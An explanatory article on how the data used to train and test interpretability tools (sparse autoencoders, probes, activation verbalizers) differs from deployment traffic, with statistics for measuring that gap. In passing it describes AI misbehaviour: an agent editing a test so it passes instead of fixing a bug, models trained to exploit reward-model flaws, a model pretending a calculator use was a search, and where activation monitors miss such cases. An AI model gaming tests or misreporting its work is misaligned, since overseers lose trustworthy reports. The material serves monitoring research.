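# Building deployment-representative data to train and validate interpretability tools

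## What interpretability tools learn from data, and why deployment differs

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is computing by examining the numbers inside it as well as its outputs. Most interpretability tools are themselves trained. Researchers run a language model over a large body of text (a corpus), record the model's internal numbers, and fit the tool to them. The corpus often consists of web documents, but people use the finished model mostly for conversations and, increasingly, for long tasks in which it runs commands, reads the results and continues on its own. Deployment-representative data is text that resembles this use closely enough for a tool's performance on the text to carry over to deployment.

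### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. It turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Most layers have two components: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

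An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. A 1,000-token conversation in a 60-layer model produces 60,000 activations. Each activation depends on all the text before its token, so the word "test" produces different vectors in a cricket report and in the fortieth message of a debugging session. A tool learns only from the activations that its training corpus produces.

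### Four kinds of tool

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ numbers and $m$ the size of the dictionary, usually many times $n$. An encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry fires, and a decoder adds the entries back up:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

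ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column $W_{d,i}$ of the decoder is one direction, and together with its firing strength $f_i(x)$ it makes up a latent. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,\|W_{d,i}\|_2\right]$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. This is the version in Anthropic's *Update on how we train SAEs*, whose authors caution that they worked on lowering the loss and left aside the fact that the loss isn't what they ultimately care about. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_x$ runs over the corpus, and that is where the data gets in. A concept that turns up once in ten million tokens contributes almost nothing to the average, so training has little reason to spend a latent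 on it.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it takes the vector $u$ that enters an MLP and computes a prediction $\hat{y}$ of the MLP's output. The reconstruction term becomes $\|\mathrm{MLP}(u)-\hat{y}\|_2^2$, with the same kind of sparsity penalty. Because a transcoder approximates one step of the model's computation, where an SAE describes a state, researchers can use it to trace how latents in one layer feed latents in later ones. Dictionary training means fitting an SAE, a transcoder or a similar sparse decomposition to activations from a corpus.

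A probe is a small classifier. To train one, researchers collect a model's activations, label each one for a property, such as whether the text is deceptive, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is near 1 for activations $h$ that have the property and near 0 for the rest. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Probes need little enough compute to run on every token. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score by cheating on its task.

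An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe an activation in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) pairs one with a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation $h$ replaces one token, and writes a short description $z$. The reconstructor then tries to reconstruct $h$ from $z$ alone. Training minimises the average of $\|h - AR(z)\|_2^2$, where $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards smaller errors. This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. Readability comes from a warm start on summaries written by another model and from a penalty that discourages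 drift. The descriptions contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and further training doesn't reduce that rate.

### Two scores

Faithfulness is how closely a tool's account matches what the model computes, as measured by a stated score on a stated distribution. For tools that reconstruct activations, the usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

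Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. A tool that always guesses the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Suppose that on web text the activations have a spread (average squared distance from their mean) of 10, and the tool's average squared error is 2. Its FVE is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. On agent runs the error might rise to 5 with the same spread, which gives 0.5. But the score would also fall to 0.5 if the error stayed at 2 and the spread shrank to 4, as it could on a set of very similar chats. Because the corpus affects both the error and the spread, a drop in FVE between two kinds of text doesn't by itself mean that the tool's squared error grew.

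Loss recovered measures how much of the model's prediction quality remains when researchers replace its activations with the tool's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Prediction loss is the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, so lower is better. If the untouched model has a loss of 2.0, the model running on reconstructions has 2.4, and the model with those activations set to zero has 10.0, the tool recovers (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0) = 95% of the loss.

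The 95% figure makes the tool look better than it is, because zeroing out a layer damages a model so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. If the baseline instead replaces each activation with the mean, giving a loss of, say, 4.0, the same tool recovers 80%. The commenter leogao objected to the zero baseline for this reason in a discussion under *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024). Bushnaq himself extrapolated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually degraded a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that the conversion to compute is hard to do well and that he reports the change in loss. That change is 0.4 in the example above, and it needs no baseline.

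### Fitting and testing are separate jobs

Developers use data to train an interpretability tool and later to evaluate it, and the two datasets can come from different sources. For example, a team can train an SAE on web text and measure its FVE on chats, which takes far less compute than training a new SAE.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fitted their verbalizers on text like that used in pretraining, the first phase of a model's training. Their headline FVE of 0.6–0.8 is, by their definition, an average over activations from a corpus, and the corpus they describe is pretraining-like text. They also used such text, including passages about Korean historical records, to study how often the verbalizer's descriptions make false claims. They then applied the verbalizer to chats, tool calls and coding sessions, where they tested whether its descriptions mentioned that the model suspected it was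 under evaluation. As they should, the descriptions mentioned this more often on evaluation transcripts than on real user traffic or internal sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This is deployment-like evidence for one use of the tool, but there is much less evidence that its other statements about the same traffic are reliable.

Unrepresentative fitting data seems to hurt some tools more than others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the reward model that graded it. The model had learned about those flaws from synthetic documents describing an invented academic study. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, AI agents auditing such a model succeeded with an SAE fitted on data that included those documents and failed with one fitted on a corpus without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fitted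 both an SAE and a verbalizer on generic text only. The SAE didn't reliably help their auditing agents, but the verbalizer did, and its descriptions sometimes named the invented study. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained the knowledge missing from its fitting corpus. This evidence comes from one model with one planted flaw.

Some researchers try to skip the fitting. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use a model's own MLP neurons as detectors, with no dictionary and no labels. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The method still depends on a corpus, because they chose neurons partly by looking at the passages that activated each one most strongly. Evaluating the detectors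 also requires choosing text to test them on.

### One coding run, five differences

The deployment distribution is the mix of inputs, outputs, formats and lengths that occurs when a model is in use. It can differ from a corpus in five ways, and a single job can show all of them. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a payments library. The agent reads thirty files, runs the test suite a dozen times, and produces a transcript of 180,000 tokens. Near the end, it edits the test to make it pass instead of fixing the bug, which is behavior a company would want its monitor to catch.

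The most obvious difference is topic. The run consists of source code, error traces and terse remarks about currency rounding. Web corpora also contain code, but in a smaller proportion, and a tool whose training minimises an average is influenced less by text that is rare in its data. The difference also matters for testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on pretraining-like passages, a verbalizer's claims about the general theme of a text are more reliable than its claims about specific details. Whether this is also true for a stack trace is an open question.

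Deployment data also differs in format. A deployed chat model receives its input in a chat template, whose fixed markers surround each message and show who is speaking. Agent runs add markers around tool calls and their results. Ordinary web pages have none of these markers, yet some of the most useful activations occur at them. In the audit of the misaligned model, mentions of reward-model bias appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Some behaviour also can't occur without the format. For example, a corpus without tool results contains no case of a model overriding one. In one test, a rigged code tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and a separate causal method supported this.

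If a team cuts its documents at 2,000 tokens, no activation in the corpus has more than 2,000 tokens of context before it, while nearly 99% of the activations in the 180,000-token coding run do. Transcript length also affects what a test can catch. To check for suspicion of being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the verbalizer at 50 random tokens per transcript. On one evaluation with responses of several thousand tokens, this flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's written output did, apparently because the relevant passage was short and the sample mostly missed it. In the coding run, the same sample would cover only one token in 3,600.

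It also matters who wrote the assistant turns. In the coding run, the agent wrote the reasoning, the commands and the edits. Researchers call such text on-policy data, meaning that the assistant turns come from the same model whose activations they study. Web pages have no assistant turns, and those in public chat collections usually come from another model. When a model writes, its activations can contain a plan that it then carries out in the next words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this when Opus 4.6 completed a couplet. At the line break, before the model had written the second line, descriptions of its activations already included "rabbit" as the coming rhyme, and changing the plan to "mouse" altered the rhyme about half the time. When a model reads text it didn't write, the text may not continue as the model expects. A tool trained only on such text has presumably had less chance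 to learn how plans relate to actions, though the couplet experiment doesn't test that directly.

The last difference is how often the property of interest occurs. Suppose the company tests a probe for test-tampering on a set in which half the runs contain it. The probe catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 4% of the good ones, so about 96% of its alarms are correct. If only one run in 1,000 contains tampering in real use, the same probe raises about 40 false alarms for roughly one true one, and only about 2% of its alarms are correct. A 4% false-alarm rate is plausible, since the check for evaluation suspicion wrongly flagged 2 of 50 Claude Code sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations.

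Fixing one of these differences doesn't necessarily fix the others. A team can match the template perfectly and still have the wrong topics, or collect real user questions and pair them with another model's answers. The residual gap is the difference that remains between a tool's data and deployment after a given remedy, and measuring it is a separate problem.

### What this means for a safety claim

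An FVE of 0.8 is an average over one set of activations and may not hold for another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) treats an interpretability method as a statistical estimator. Its explanations are estimates from sampled data, so they need uncertainty estimates and tests against alternative hypotheses. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Similarly, the paper notes, SAEs, probes and other methods can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a tool works on deployment traffic.

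The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes the same point against a recent result from Goodfire. Goodfire found that switching off the weakest 92% of a model's neuron activations raised its loss by only 2.9%. The post questions which prompts this holds for and calls for the same measurements on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish and patterns the model must learn on the spot, because the case for interpretability rests on anticipating behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Most of these are also rare in ordinary traffic, so even a corpus that matched deployment exactly would contain few examples of them.

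Interpretability tools have the shortest record on the traffic that worries safety teams most. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models in complex environments, with agentic behaviour and with long chains of thought. Companies are using such tools anyway. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms, towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps.

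According to Lindsey, monitoring methods that inspect activations directly are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, though they can already help find problems that reading the model's output might miss. The evidence above also seems to support using them as backups. A backup monitor is useful if it sometimes catches what other checks miss, and a handful of confirmed catches can show this. Relying on one as the primary monitor requires knowing its miss rate on the traffic it monitors, including runs like the 180,000-token one, and no score computed on web documents can provide that rate.

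## Measuring how far a corpus is from deployment

How badly a score from web documents can mislead depends on how the documents differ from deployment, and on whether the tool makes its errors where they differ. Let $P$ be the distribution of the corpus, $Q$ the deployment distribution, and $\ell(x)$ the tool's error on an item $x$, which can be a document, a transcript or a single activation. The expected errors are

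$$E_P = \sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x), \qquad E_Q = \sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x), \qquad E_Q - E_P = \sum_x \big(q(x)-p(x)\big)\,\ell(x)$$

Suppose an SAE has an average squared error of 2 on web text and 5 on chats. On a corpus of 95% web text and 5% chat, its expected error is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.15. In a deployment split evenly between the two, its expected error is 3.5. The corpus and deployment errors would match if the SAE did equally well on all text. With more kinds of text, they could also match by chance, if increases in error from some kinds offset decreases from others.

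### Changes in inputs, base rates and models

Covariate shift means the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines it as a change in $p(x)$ and contrasts it with semantic shift, a change in $p(y|x)$, where $y$ is the label. Moving a test-tampering probe from short Python exercises to a payments library is an example of covariate shift, because the transcripts change but the definition of tampering does not.

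Base-rate shift is a change in the proportion of positives, while the positives and the negatives each look the same as before. It happens when the tampering probe moves from a balanced test set to real use, where tampering is rare. Base-rate shift is easy to confuse with class imbalance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on data with 5% to 95% positives, but they gave each test set the same ratio as its training set. Their experiment measures how well probes learn from imbalanced data, but not how they perform when the ratio changes after training.

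The model can also change, and then the same text produces different activations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fitted an SAE to the base GPT-4o model on pretraining documents, with a context length of 1,024 tokens, and then applied it to chats on post-trained versions of the model. Both the text and the model had changed, so poor reconstruction on those chats wouldn't be enough to tell which change was responsible.

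A team can separate the two by changing one thing at a time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* for OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave. To isolate the change in inputs, they had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. To isolate the effect of an imperfect test environment, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own conversations with what it had done in production. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and observed 35.2. Most of that error seems to have come from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. A team could use the same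 design for an SAE by scoring it with the old and new models on the same chats, then with one model on the old and new text.

### Reweighting the corpus

If a team knows how the proportions differ, it can correct a score without collecting any new text. It multiplies each item's error by an importance weight, $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, which is above 1 for items that are more common in deployment than in the corpus:

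$$\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x) = E_Q$$

Take a corpus of 100,000 documents, 95% web text and 5% chat, and a target that is half of each. Every web document gets a weight of 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.53, and every chat gets 0.50/0.05 = 10. The correction makes the score noisier, because 5,000 chats now determine half of it. The effective sample size estimates how many unweighted documents would give an equally precise average:

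$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{100{,}000^2}{95{,}000 \times 0.526^2 + 5{,}000 \times 10^2} \approx 19{,}000$$

If the corpus had contained only 100 chats, each would have needed a weight of 500, and the effective sample would have been about 400. The formula also assumes that errors vary about as much on chats as on web text. If they vary more on chats, even the estimate of 19,000 is too high.

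With two groups, this is the same as scoring web text and chats separately and averaging the two results, though keeping the results separate is usually more informative. The weights correct only the proportions of the groups. If the 5,000 chats are short homework questions and users now paste in whole contracts, a weight of 10 gives more influence to chats that don't resemble current use.

Agent runs are a worse case because the example corpus has none, so $p(x) = 0$ while $q(x) > 0$, and the weight is undefined. Reweighting can't fix this support gap, because the corpus has no agent runs on which to measure the probe's error. Suppose a probe misses 10% of bad transcripts on everything the corpus covers, and a fifth of the bad transcripts in deployment are agent runs. Its overall miss rate could be from 8%, if it catches every bad agent run, to 28%, if it misses them all. Narrowing that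 range requires scoring the probe on agent runs.

Developers sometimes leave a support gap in the fitting data on purpose. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They left long prompts out of both training and validation because including them would have raised training costs more than tenfold. They included long prompts in the test set, along with jailbreaks that the training data also lacked. Testing on long prompts showed that existing probe designs generalize poorly from short contexts to long ones, which they could not have learned by reweighting the short prompts.

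### The classifier test

Nobody can write down $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for whole transcripts, but a classifier can compare samples from the two. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw equal numbers of items from the corpus and from deployment, and label them 0 and 1.
2. Shuffle them and hold some out.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to tell the two apart.
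4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out items.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance.

If the two distributions are identical, the classifier's expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ independent held-out items. With 2,000 items that is 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy of 53% is unlikely to be due to chance, although the difference would be small in practice. Two thousand activations from twenty conversations are far from independent, and a classifier trained on some tokens of a conversation may recognise the others. Splitting the data by conversation prevents that recognition but doesn't make the activations independent.

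The held-out error $\varepsilon$ can then be converted into a distance. The usual formula, which *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020) gives as an approximation to a more abstract measure, is

$$d = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

A classifier that guesses at random gives 0, perfect separation gives 2, and 90% accuracy gives 1.6. The same classifier also provides importance weights. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ equals an ideal classifier's odds times a known constant. With equal sample sizes the constant is 1, so a document with a 0.9 probability of coming from deployment gets a weight of 9. As separation becomes perfect, the odds approach zero or infinity and the weights become useless, which is how a support gap appears in this test.

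A measured distance needs a baseline, because even two samples of real traffic differ a little. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared language models playing the part of users with real people from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. A linear classifier told real users from simulated ones with 91% to 99.6% accuracy across 24 simulators. The paper also reports Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric distance between distributions. On coding tasks, the closest simulator scored 0.246, about nine times the 0.028 for real users compared with other real users who had similar goals.

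To improve a corpus, a team needs to find out what distinguishes it from deployment data, because the classifier's accuracy alone doesn't identify what to change. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the items that the classifier labels most confidently and the features it relies on. Mehri and colleagues took a similar approach with clusters of user behaviour. They found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro played the user, it rarely reproduced the terse, transactional messages that real people send, and it produced too many thanks and pleasantries.

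Low classifier accuracy is weaker evidence than high accuracy, because the classifier may have learned the wrong cues. In *ConvApparel* (2026), a classifier trained to detect prompt-only simulators recognised about 4% of the conversations from fine-tuned simulators, while one trained on fine-tuned simulators detected the prompt-only ones with 98% accuracy. A classifier reused from an earlier comparison can therefore make a corpus look realistic when it isn't. The same caution applies when a language model acts as the classifier. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same coding session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. After they gave the simulator the codebase, past tool results and other aids, this judge's choices were close to chance, at 49.5%.

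### Text or activations?

Running the test on text lets people read what separates the samples. But an SAE or a probe takes activations as input, and two texts that differ only in their chat template can produce quite different activations. Running the test on activations measures the difference in the tool's own inputs. However, format and length are often so easy to detect that the classifier learns little else.

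In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained linear classifiers on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from real users' prompts, and found that the classifiers had mostly learned to detect layout. The benchmark questions were originally about twice as long, with a median of 248 characters against 113, but the classifier still separated the two sets almost perfectly after she matched their lengths. When another model rewrote the user prompts in multiple-choice and similar benchmark formats, the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect.

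When she trained a new classifier on data with both formats in each class, the error on the rewritten prompts fell to 7.2%. However, the conversational "evaluation" prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, so the classifier may rely partly on features of that dataset.

A quick check is to test how well trivial cues alone distinguish a corpus from deployment data. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens. If length alone separates a corpus from deployment with 95% accuracy, then 97% accuracy from a probe on activations is very weak evidence that the two differ in content.

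If deployed chats have a template and the corpus doesn't, the tool will encounter that difference in use, so the measurement should include it. It makes sense to report the distance twice, once on the data as it stands and once with format and length matched. The second figure estimates what would remain after the team fixed the template. Differences in authorship should not always be removed either. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compared only user turns, because assistants differ in style and their turns made simulated conversations perfectly identifiable. That is reasonable for judging simulated users, but for an SAE meant to monitor the assistant, it would discard the on-policy difference that matters most.

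A few enormous activations can dominate an average, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found in vision models. One SAE had an FVE of 0.987 over all positions but 0.66 on the positions that carried image content. Similar outliers in a language-model corpus, for example at template markers, would distort both FVE and any distance that averages over the activations.

A distance measured over all activations can also overstate how badly a probe will transfer, because two corpora can differ greatly along directions the probe doesn't need. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tested deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three held-out datasets. When the probes were restricted to a small set of directions from the training activations, they did nearly as well as probes trained on the new data.

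Comparing raw text can also understate the gap. When Mehri and colleagues compared simulators with real users on raw conversations instead of descriptions of user behaviour, every simulator looked close, because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary. No single representation seems to be correct, which is a good reason to measure in more than one.

### What a distance can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that connects such a distance to a tool's error. It applies to yes-or-no classifiers, so it covers probes but not an SAE's reconstruction error. For a probe $h$ from a family of possible probes, and leaving out a term for sampling error,

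$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \le \varepsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_P$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the error rates on the corpus and in deployment. The distance $d$ is twice the largest difference between $P$ and $Q$ in how often two probes from the family disagree. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest combined error on $P$ and $Q$ that any single probe in the family can reach.

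To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the probe with that smallest combined error. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of $d$, their disagreement rate is at most $d/2$ higher in deployment than on the corpus. On the corpus, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

In practice the bound is usually too loose to guarantee low error in deployment. Suppose a linear probe has a 3% error on the corpus and a linear classifier separates corpus from deployment data with 95% accuracy. Then $d$ is at least about 1.8, so the upper bound on the probe's deployment error is at least about 93% plus $\lambda$.

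The larger problem is $\lambda$, which depends on labels from deployment. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which everything except $\lambda$ looks perfect. Corpus items are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the upper half are positive. Deployment items are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the lower half are positive. A rule that marks everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive is always right. Shifting the corpus up by 1 and deployment down by 1 makes both fill the interval from 0 to 1, so any distance between them is zero. But every point now has opposite labels in the corpus and in deployment, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 100%. An activation space that blurred the difference between web text and agent runs could make a probe fail in the same way.

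*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) notes that estimating the best rule for deployment requires deployment labels. Checking $\lambda$ therefore requires them too, but a team with enough labels to estimate $\lambda$ could skip the bound and measure the probe's deployment error directly.

### What a small distance can hide

The evidence is mixed on whether a smaller distance means less damage. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned small language models on one slice of WildChat and tested them on another. They measured similarity with MAUVE, which ranges from 0 to 1, and random samples of the same prompts averaged 0.96. A judge compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the slice being tested.

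| Slices differ by | Average MAUVE (higher is closer) | Share of comparisons lost |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% |

Groups of users were closer to each other than time periods were, yet the loss rate was about twice as high between groups. The design may partly explain this, since the rival model in the time comparison was trained on a period that included the first model's own. Within the time comparison, similarity fell and losses tended to rise as the lag grew. Distance may therefore be a fair guide to losses among shifts of the same kind but a poor one across different kinds. These experiments measured the quality of a model's answers, so applying their results to the faithfulness of interpretability tools is an extrapolation.

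Most work on activations tests transfer directly instead of measuring the distance between datasets, and the results suggest that a single distance isn't enough to predict transfer. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight datasets with covariate shift, such as translated text or altered names. Probes built on SAE latents often generalised worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. Both faced the same shift, so no distance between the datasets could have predicted the difference. Transfer also depends on direction, but a symmetric distance has the same value both ways. *How Much is Left?* (2026) studied probes that estimate how many tokens a model has yet to write. Probes trained on natural text beat a simple baseline in 10 of 18 tests on synthetic tasks, while probes trained on synthetic tasks beat it in 0 of 22 tests on natural text.

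For safety, the worst difference to miss is one that is rare and important. A corpus might match deployment exactly, except that one deployment run in 1,000 involves test-tampering and no corpus run does. The best possible classifier would then distinguish corpus runs from deployment runs with 50.05% accuracy, and it would take about a million held-out runs for the excess over 50% to equal even one standard deviation of chance. The distance would be 0.002, which looks excellent, and a probe that missed every case of tampering would add only 0.1 percentage points to its overall error. Finding such cases requires deliberate oversampling, with importance weights to correct the distortion.

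All these measures also need a sample of deployment traffic, which is rarely complete. Williams and colleagues had access to OpenAI's production traffic, but they excluded temporary chats, enterprise and API traffic, and conversations with file attachments, and they warn that their rates best represent the remaining traffic. Outside researchers usually have to measure the distance to a stand-in such as WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and they can't measure how far WildChat is from current traffic.

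## Chat-template, role and tool-call tokens

Chat logs, whether WildChat's or a company's own, usually store a conversation as a list of messages. Software uses the chat template to turn this list into the sequence of tokens that the model processes. If a team skips this step or gets it slightly wrong, it trains its tool on activations that the deployed model never produces, even if the conversations are real.

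### One tool call as the model receives it

Suppose a developer asks an assistant whose only tool runs tests, "Does the refund test pass?" In a common format, the sequence starts with a marker that opens a message, then the role name "system" and a line break. The message then contains the operator's instructions, a description of the tool and its arguments (the tool schema), and an explanation of how to write a call. A closing marker ends the message. The developer's question follows between the same two markers, with "user" as the role name. The software then adds another opening marker and the role name "assistant". From there, the model generates a marker that opens a tool call, a line such as `{"name": "run_test", "arguments": {"test": "refund"}}`, a marker that ends the call, and the marker that closes the message.

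The software runs the test and gets "expected 10.00, got 9.99". The template determines where this result goes. The template in *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) puts it between two tags inside a message whose role is "user". The software then opens a second assistant message, and the model answers, "No, it's off by a cent." The developer typed one message, but the model processed five, with ten markers at their boundaries and four more around the call and its result.

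Templates differ between models, so a corpus rendered for one model can be wrong for another. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints two templates. One puts the role name between a pair of header markers, and the other inserts a default system message, "You are a helpful assistant", that no operator wrote. Gemma-3 has no tool role (Chen, Su and colleagues, *The Self-Correction Illusion*, 2026).

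### Why marker activations are unusual

The same few markers occur in every conversation, so a marker's identity carries almost no information about the topic. Its activation varies only with the tokens before it, so only markers after the user's question can carry information about that question. These markers are also the last tokens before the reply, so they are a convenient place for the model to summarize the turn.

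Some tokens also have very large activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) adopts a definition under which a model has massive activations if its largest activation value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them as limited to a few tokens, a few coordinates and the intermediate layers. They often occur at the first token of a sequence, which is a template marker in templates without a separate beginning-of-sequence token.

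The previous section described how such outliers inflate FVE in vision models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds the same problem in language models. In the middle layers of ten models, a single direction held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. If $w$ is that direction's share, then

$$1-\text{FVE} = w\,(1-\text{FVE}_{\text{dir}}) + (1-w)(1-\text{FVE}_{\text{rest}})$$

An SAE can score high on explained variance by fitting a single high-variance direction almost perfectly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside that direction. These measurements used Wikipedia text without chat markers, so they don't show how large the effect is at each marker in a rendered conversation.

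### What models compute at the markers

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested whether refusals depend on the template region, meaning the markers between the user's text and the reply. They gave six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families harmful requests paired with harmless ones of equal length. On the harmful requests, some attention moved from the request to the template region. To test whether the models relied on that region, they replaced the values that attention heads took from either the request or the template region with values from a harmless request, and left the other region unchanged. They then used a linear probe to estimate whether the model would comply with the harmful request.

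Changing the template region in a few heads moved the estimate a lot, while changing the request itself had much less effect in most models. The initial decision to refuse seems to depend mainly on information the model gathers after the request ends. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that in several model families, activations at the assistant header linearly separate harmful from harmless content, even when researchers insert the header deep inside a reply. Both results fit the earlier audit in which a verbalizer mentioned reward-model bias most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

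The decision to call a tool is also visible just before the reply. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built 500 pairs of coding prompts for Qwen3-8B that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss". The model called the tool for the first prompt in each pair and answered in text for the second. When they copied the layer-24 activation at the last prompt token from the first prompt to the second, the model switched to a tool call in every held-out pair. They had kept only pairs with a clear contrast, so this 100% rate overstates the effect on ordinary prompts. The average difference between the paired activations had weaker effects in telecom agent runs of about 5,000 to 16,000 tokens. Adding it produced a call at 70% of the points where the model had answered in text, and subtracting it prevented 37% of the calls.

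Whether the model called the tool depended strongly on the system message. When Gong and colleagues removed the explanation of how to write a call, calls nearly stopped. When they kept only that explanation, the model called the tool almost every time, whatever the verb. The tool schema made the decision depend on the request, although replacing it with other text of the same length preserved part of that effect. A corpus that keeps the messages but drops the schemas will therefore misrepresent activations at the point where the model decides whether to call a tool.

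Researchers have already built probes for these decisions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) predicts from SAE latents whether an agent needs a tool and how risky its next call is. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) recovers which calls in a run depend on earlier ones. A probe on SAE latents can use only the information the SAE preserves, so poor reconstruction at tool-call positions limits the probe even when its labels are good.

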